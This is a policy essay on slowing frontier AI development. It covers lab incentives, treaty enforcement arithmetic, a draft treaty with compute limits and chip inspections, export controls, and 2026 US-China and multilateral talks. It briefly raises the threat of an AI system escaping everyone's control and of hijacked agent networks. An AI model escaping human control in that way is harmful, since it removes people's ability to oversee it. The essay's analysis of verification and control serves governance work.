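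Critics suspect that the call for a slowdown was a bid to shape regulation. In 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it. After the White House accord, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to consider the matter closed. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. One, for example, would make competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf would prefer the Federal Trade Commission to hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

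Seeking a competitive advantage explains Anthropic's behaviour better than its rivals'. If common limits would preserve Anthropic's lead, Altman and Musk had a reason to oppose them, but both endorsed the idea within a day. They may have expected Congress to do nothing, in which case they lost nothing by agreeing. Amodei's later proposals are also less convenient for his company than Karpf suggests, because developers would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

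Martin and Axios favour a third explanation, that the companies would like to slow down but cannot trust one another. Both call this a prisoner's dilemma, but Martin describes something closer to an assurance game, in which better verification should change what the companies do.

The evaluators make it possible to test whether the companies keep racing because neither can be sure the other would slow down. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other had slowed down. It would then be much like the shared auditor in Felstead's table, with the same moderate antitrust risk if the companies tied their own pauses to its findings. Its access at OpenAI may also be too narrow. But if METR got enough access, regulators said they would not object, and both companies still carried on at full speed, their leaders could no longer blame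 a lack of assurance about each other. They would have to point to Google, Meta, xAI or China, or admit that they would rather race.

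## Can either approach bind rival states?

No outside evaluator can tell the American government whether China has slowed down, as METR can tell Anthropic about OpenAI. There is also no authority above states that can punish a government for breaking its word, the way a regulator can fine a company and have courts and police help it collect. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, as the Soviet Union could while it was secretly making biological weapons.

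The decision rule still applies to governments, but its terms change. The gain from proceeding (G) includes military power, and the loss from falling behind (F) includes the danger of losing a war to a rival with better AI. The expected legal penalty is close to zero. But a government that cares about its citizens counts harm to them as its own loss, so its expected harm (H) covers much more than a company's. A government that believed the warnings about AI would therefore have more reason than a company to hold back.

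### Treaties that enforce themselves

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when no court can enforce a treaty, each party must do better by staying in than by leaving, given how the others will respond. He found that when cooperation would achieve a great deal, each country is also strongly tempted to leave and let the others bear the cost, and in simple versions of his model only a handful stay. That is a worse problem for the climate than for frontier AI, since most of the leading AI developers are in two countries. A treaty can also make it less attractive to stay out, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined.

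Secret cheating is harder to deal with than open withdrawal. Suppose a government gains 10 by breaking a limit on AI if nobody finds out, and loses 15 if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the breach is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 15 × p = 10 − 25p

This is negative once p exceeds 40%, so a government that expects better odds of detection than that will keep to the limit. The required chance depends heavily on the circumstances:

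| Situation | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| The original example | 40% |
| The other parties punish only half the breaches they find | 80% |
| The secret gain is 100 instead of 10 | 87% |
| The leaders' own moral reluctance costs them 4, whether or not anyone finds out | 24% |
| Public condemnation costs them an extra 4 if someone finds out | 34% |

Norms and penalties work together here. Moral reluctance helps more than condemnation because it also restrains secret projects. But neither would help much if leaders thought superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage, the case in the third row.

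The other parties have to impose the loss of 15, and they will do so only if it suits them. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. A threat to resume AI development is easier to believe, because in the game between two labs, racing was the best reply to a rival that raced. But carrying out that threat would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

A shared fear of disaster can make cooperation easier, especially when the parties know where the danger begins. In a laboratory experiment on climate negotiations published in 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups nearly always cooperated to avoid a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it is too dangerous to build, so each government can persuade itself that one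 more model will be safe.

### What inspectors could see

Verification raises p. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) examined how this might work for AI. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone.

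The plan by Scher and colleagues starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. The researchers measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and think a data centre equivalent to 100,000 of them is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. The researchers are unsure whether one equivalent to 1,000 could be found, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

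Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to check the results. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but a version robust enough to resist a government might take two to five years to develop.

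Research is much harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. But a handful of people looking for a better training method on ordinary computers might go undetected. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a secret data centre and a 10% chance of finding such a team, the data centre would be worth −12.5 to the cheating government and the team 7.5, so the treaty would deter only the data centre.

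Several weak methods of detection can add up to a strong one. If intelligence services, inspectors and whistleblowers each had an independent 20% chance of discovering a breach, the chance of discovery would be 36% with any two of them and 49% with all three, which is enough to deter a breach in the original example. A norm among researchers could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, because someone who thinks secret work on superintelligence is wrong is more likely to report it. But a whistleblower in an authoritarian state would take a far greater risk than one in California.

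The plan's largest blind spot, the running of existing models, has grown since the plan appeared. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running these models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. A year later, OpenAI's agents were doing more than three days of work for every human workday. From outside, a data centre running such agents looks much like one serving customers. The researchers had warned that once AI could do much of its own development, a treaty would also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive checks.

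### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft treaty in the same work would stop the growth of general AI capabilities for as long as it took to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades. It limits training by the number of computing operations:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
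| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

The ban's size threshold is one hundredth of the one California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The ban would have ruled out some leading models of 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.

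Each government would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so small-scale cheating would be slow. But the drafters estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years of such progress, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in under three months. The draft therefore also prohibits research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips.

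An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the treaty. If evidence pointed to a hidden site, the council could demand an inspection, and the host government would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so under the current draft either power could veto an inspection of itself. Both would keep using their own intelligence services to look for hidden sites, and a veto would arouse suspicion. Even so, the inspections would bind smaller countries more tightly than the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

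Enforcement has the same weakness. The council could call for sanctions or require a government to give up its chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the treaty, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. That threat might deter a small state. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would accept an attack on its own data centres. The main deterrent for each would be the prospect of the other resuming its own programme.

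Scher and colleagues acknowledge their treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring to repress people. The United States would also give up its technological lead, so it would have more reason than China to stay out. The drafters still think racing is worse in every important respect, including the concentration of power, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. That judgment depends on the danger being very large. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, but someone who put the chance at one in a million would probably think the drawbacks far outweigh the benefits. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

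### Withholding chips

Export controls are the main penalty that one state already imposes on another over AI. Without advanced chips, a rival's developers have to train smaller models or pay more for each one. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which would give them a reason to join.

Export controls give a rival state a reason to obey a limit only if its access to chips depends on whether it obeys. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 8 to a government. If suppliers withdraw it only when they catch the government breaking the limit, the loss from detection rises from 15 to 23, and the chance of detection needed to deter a breach falls from 40% to about 30%. If suppliers withhold the chips whatever the government does, it can't gain access by obeying, and the threshold stays at 40%.

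American controls on China have mostly aimed to preserve a lead, and China could not get them lifted by promising to slow its AI research. Chip sales have not followed diplomacy closely either. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not moving in September, four months after the two presidents first discussed AI guardrails.

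Unconditional controls can still slow a rival by making some projects impossible, as restrictions on OpenAI's computing did. But they also give the rival a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as China is doing. Each chip from a supply chain that foreign inspectors have never seen makes later verification harder. Controls would be more useful to a treaty if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections, though chips exported under such a deal would be hard to recover if it failed.

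### How much time a lead buys

Amodei and others argue that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If China keeps its present pace, American developers with a six-month lead could stop completely for six months before China caught up. If they instead worked at half speed, China would catch up after a year, in which they would have done six months' work. Either way, they would gain six months for safety research.

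The lead may be shorter than that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in hacking, but it came out a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. These comparisons cover only released models. American companies have stronger models in-house, so their research lead could be longer. However, a thief who copied the best model's files could erase much of that lead overnight.

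None of these figures comes close to the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei hopes for. So by his own argument, a unilateral slowdown would achieve only a small part of what he wants, and the rest would require China's cooperation.

The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, China would also slow down when the Americans did. A six-month lead would then last a year, because the gap would close only half as fast. But a policy of slowing down only while ahead gives China a reason to hurry, since American restraint would end as soon as China caught up. In an assurance game, that could lead a rival to race when it would otherwise have been cautious.

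The argument also assumes that the main danger is China winning. If the main danger is a system that escapes everyone's control, an American company that builds it first to stay ahead protects no one.

Joint restraint would provide more time. Scher and colleagues thought that an agreement between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. That is much closer to what Amodei hopes for, and a two-country agreement would be easier to negotiate and verify than a global one.

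### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but only in general terms. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this announcement with the version from China's State Council, which is almost identical but calls the technology AI. In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

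China's official account of the visit used stronger language than the American one. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), it said Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump was meanwhile resisting curbs in public and had told the UN that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Xi's words committed China to little, because they set no limit on what Chinese developers may build. But when a government endorses human control in its own documents, other governments can hold it to that, and Trump had declined to give even such an endorsement.

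Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI: "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, reports that Bessent distinguished this agreement from the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Both sides could therefore honour it fully without slowing their development of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. An inspector could hardly check compliance, since software that recommends a target may differ very little from software that attacks one.

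The incident channel is more promising. A hijacked network of AI agents could look like a deliberate attack by the country it came from, and a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. The channel would do less to expose cheating, because a government breaking a limit would not use it to report itself.

### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to build a broader norm. On September 21, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. More detailed proposals followed in November:

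| Initiative | Support so far | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 9 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Neither signed |
| UN framework, proposed November 23 | The Secretary-General's call to all members | Both are members, but Trump rejects international governance of AI |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 30 | Britain, for its 2027 presidency of the G20 | Both belong to the G20, but neither has agreed to the compact |

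The Paris Call contains the most specific promises. Developers that signed it promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, so this promise covers the automated research that most release rules miss. They also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase that lets the developer decide when an evaluation is appropriate. They commit to reporting incidents, sharing information and running early warning systems, but they set no deadlines for reports and have yet to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

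The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. It is also unclear whether verification is an urgent priority. The French and Dutch governments' versions list it as one, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence.

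Who signs matters more than how many sign. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone joined after the first list appeared, but few of the nine states host a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and both signed. Google and Meta did not, so the signatories still cannot count on their main rivals to do the same.

Britain's proposal would bring the missing governments into the talks. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree that people should be able to understand and stop AI systems, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check their work, and that AI should serve the public. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) warns specifically about recursive self-improvement and promises that the AI Security Institute will publish draft standards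 before the next G20 meeting. It does not mention inspections of other countries or any consequence for ignoring the standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs both the United States and China.

Burnham has also put the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids burdening British companies with rules their rivals escape. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could bind part of a frontier developer now. A government that put that burden on its own companies first would give other governments better evidence of its intentions than another declaration would.

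At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He can propose a treaty but cannot make states sign it, and his term ends in December 2026, long before the deadline.

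The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments could start on these methods before settling how much AI development to allow. American and Chinese engineers could test ways of monitoring chips at a few data centres that both sides had declared, and learn how often they would miss cheating. Secure chips may take two to five years, and if governments wait for a treaty, that work will start only after it is signed.
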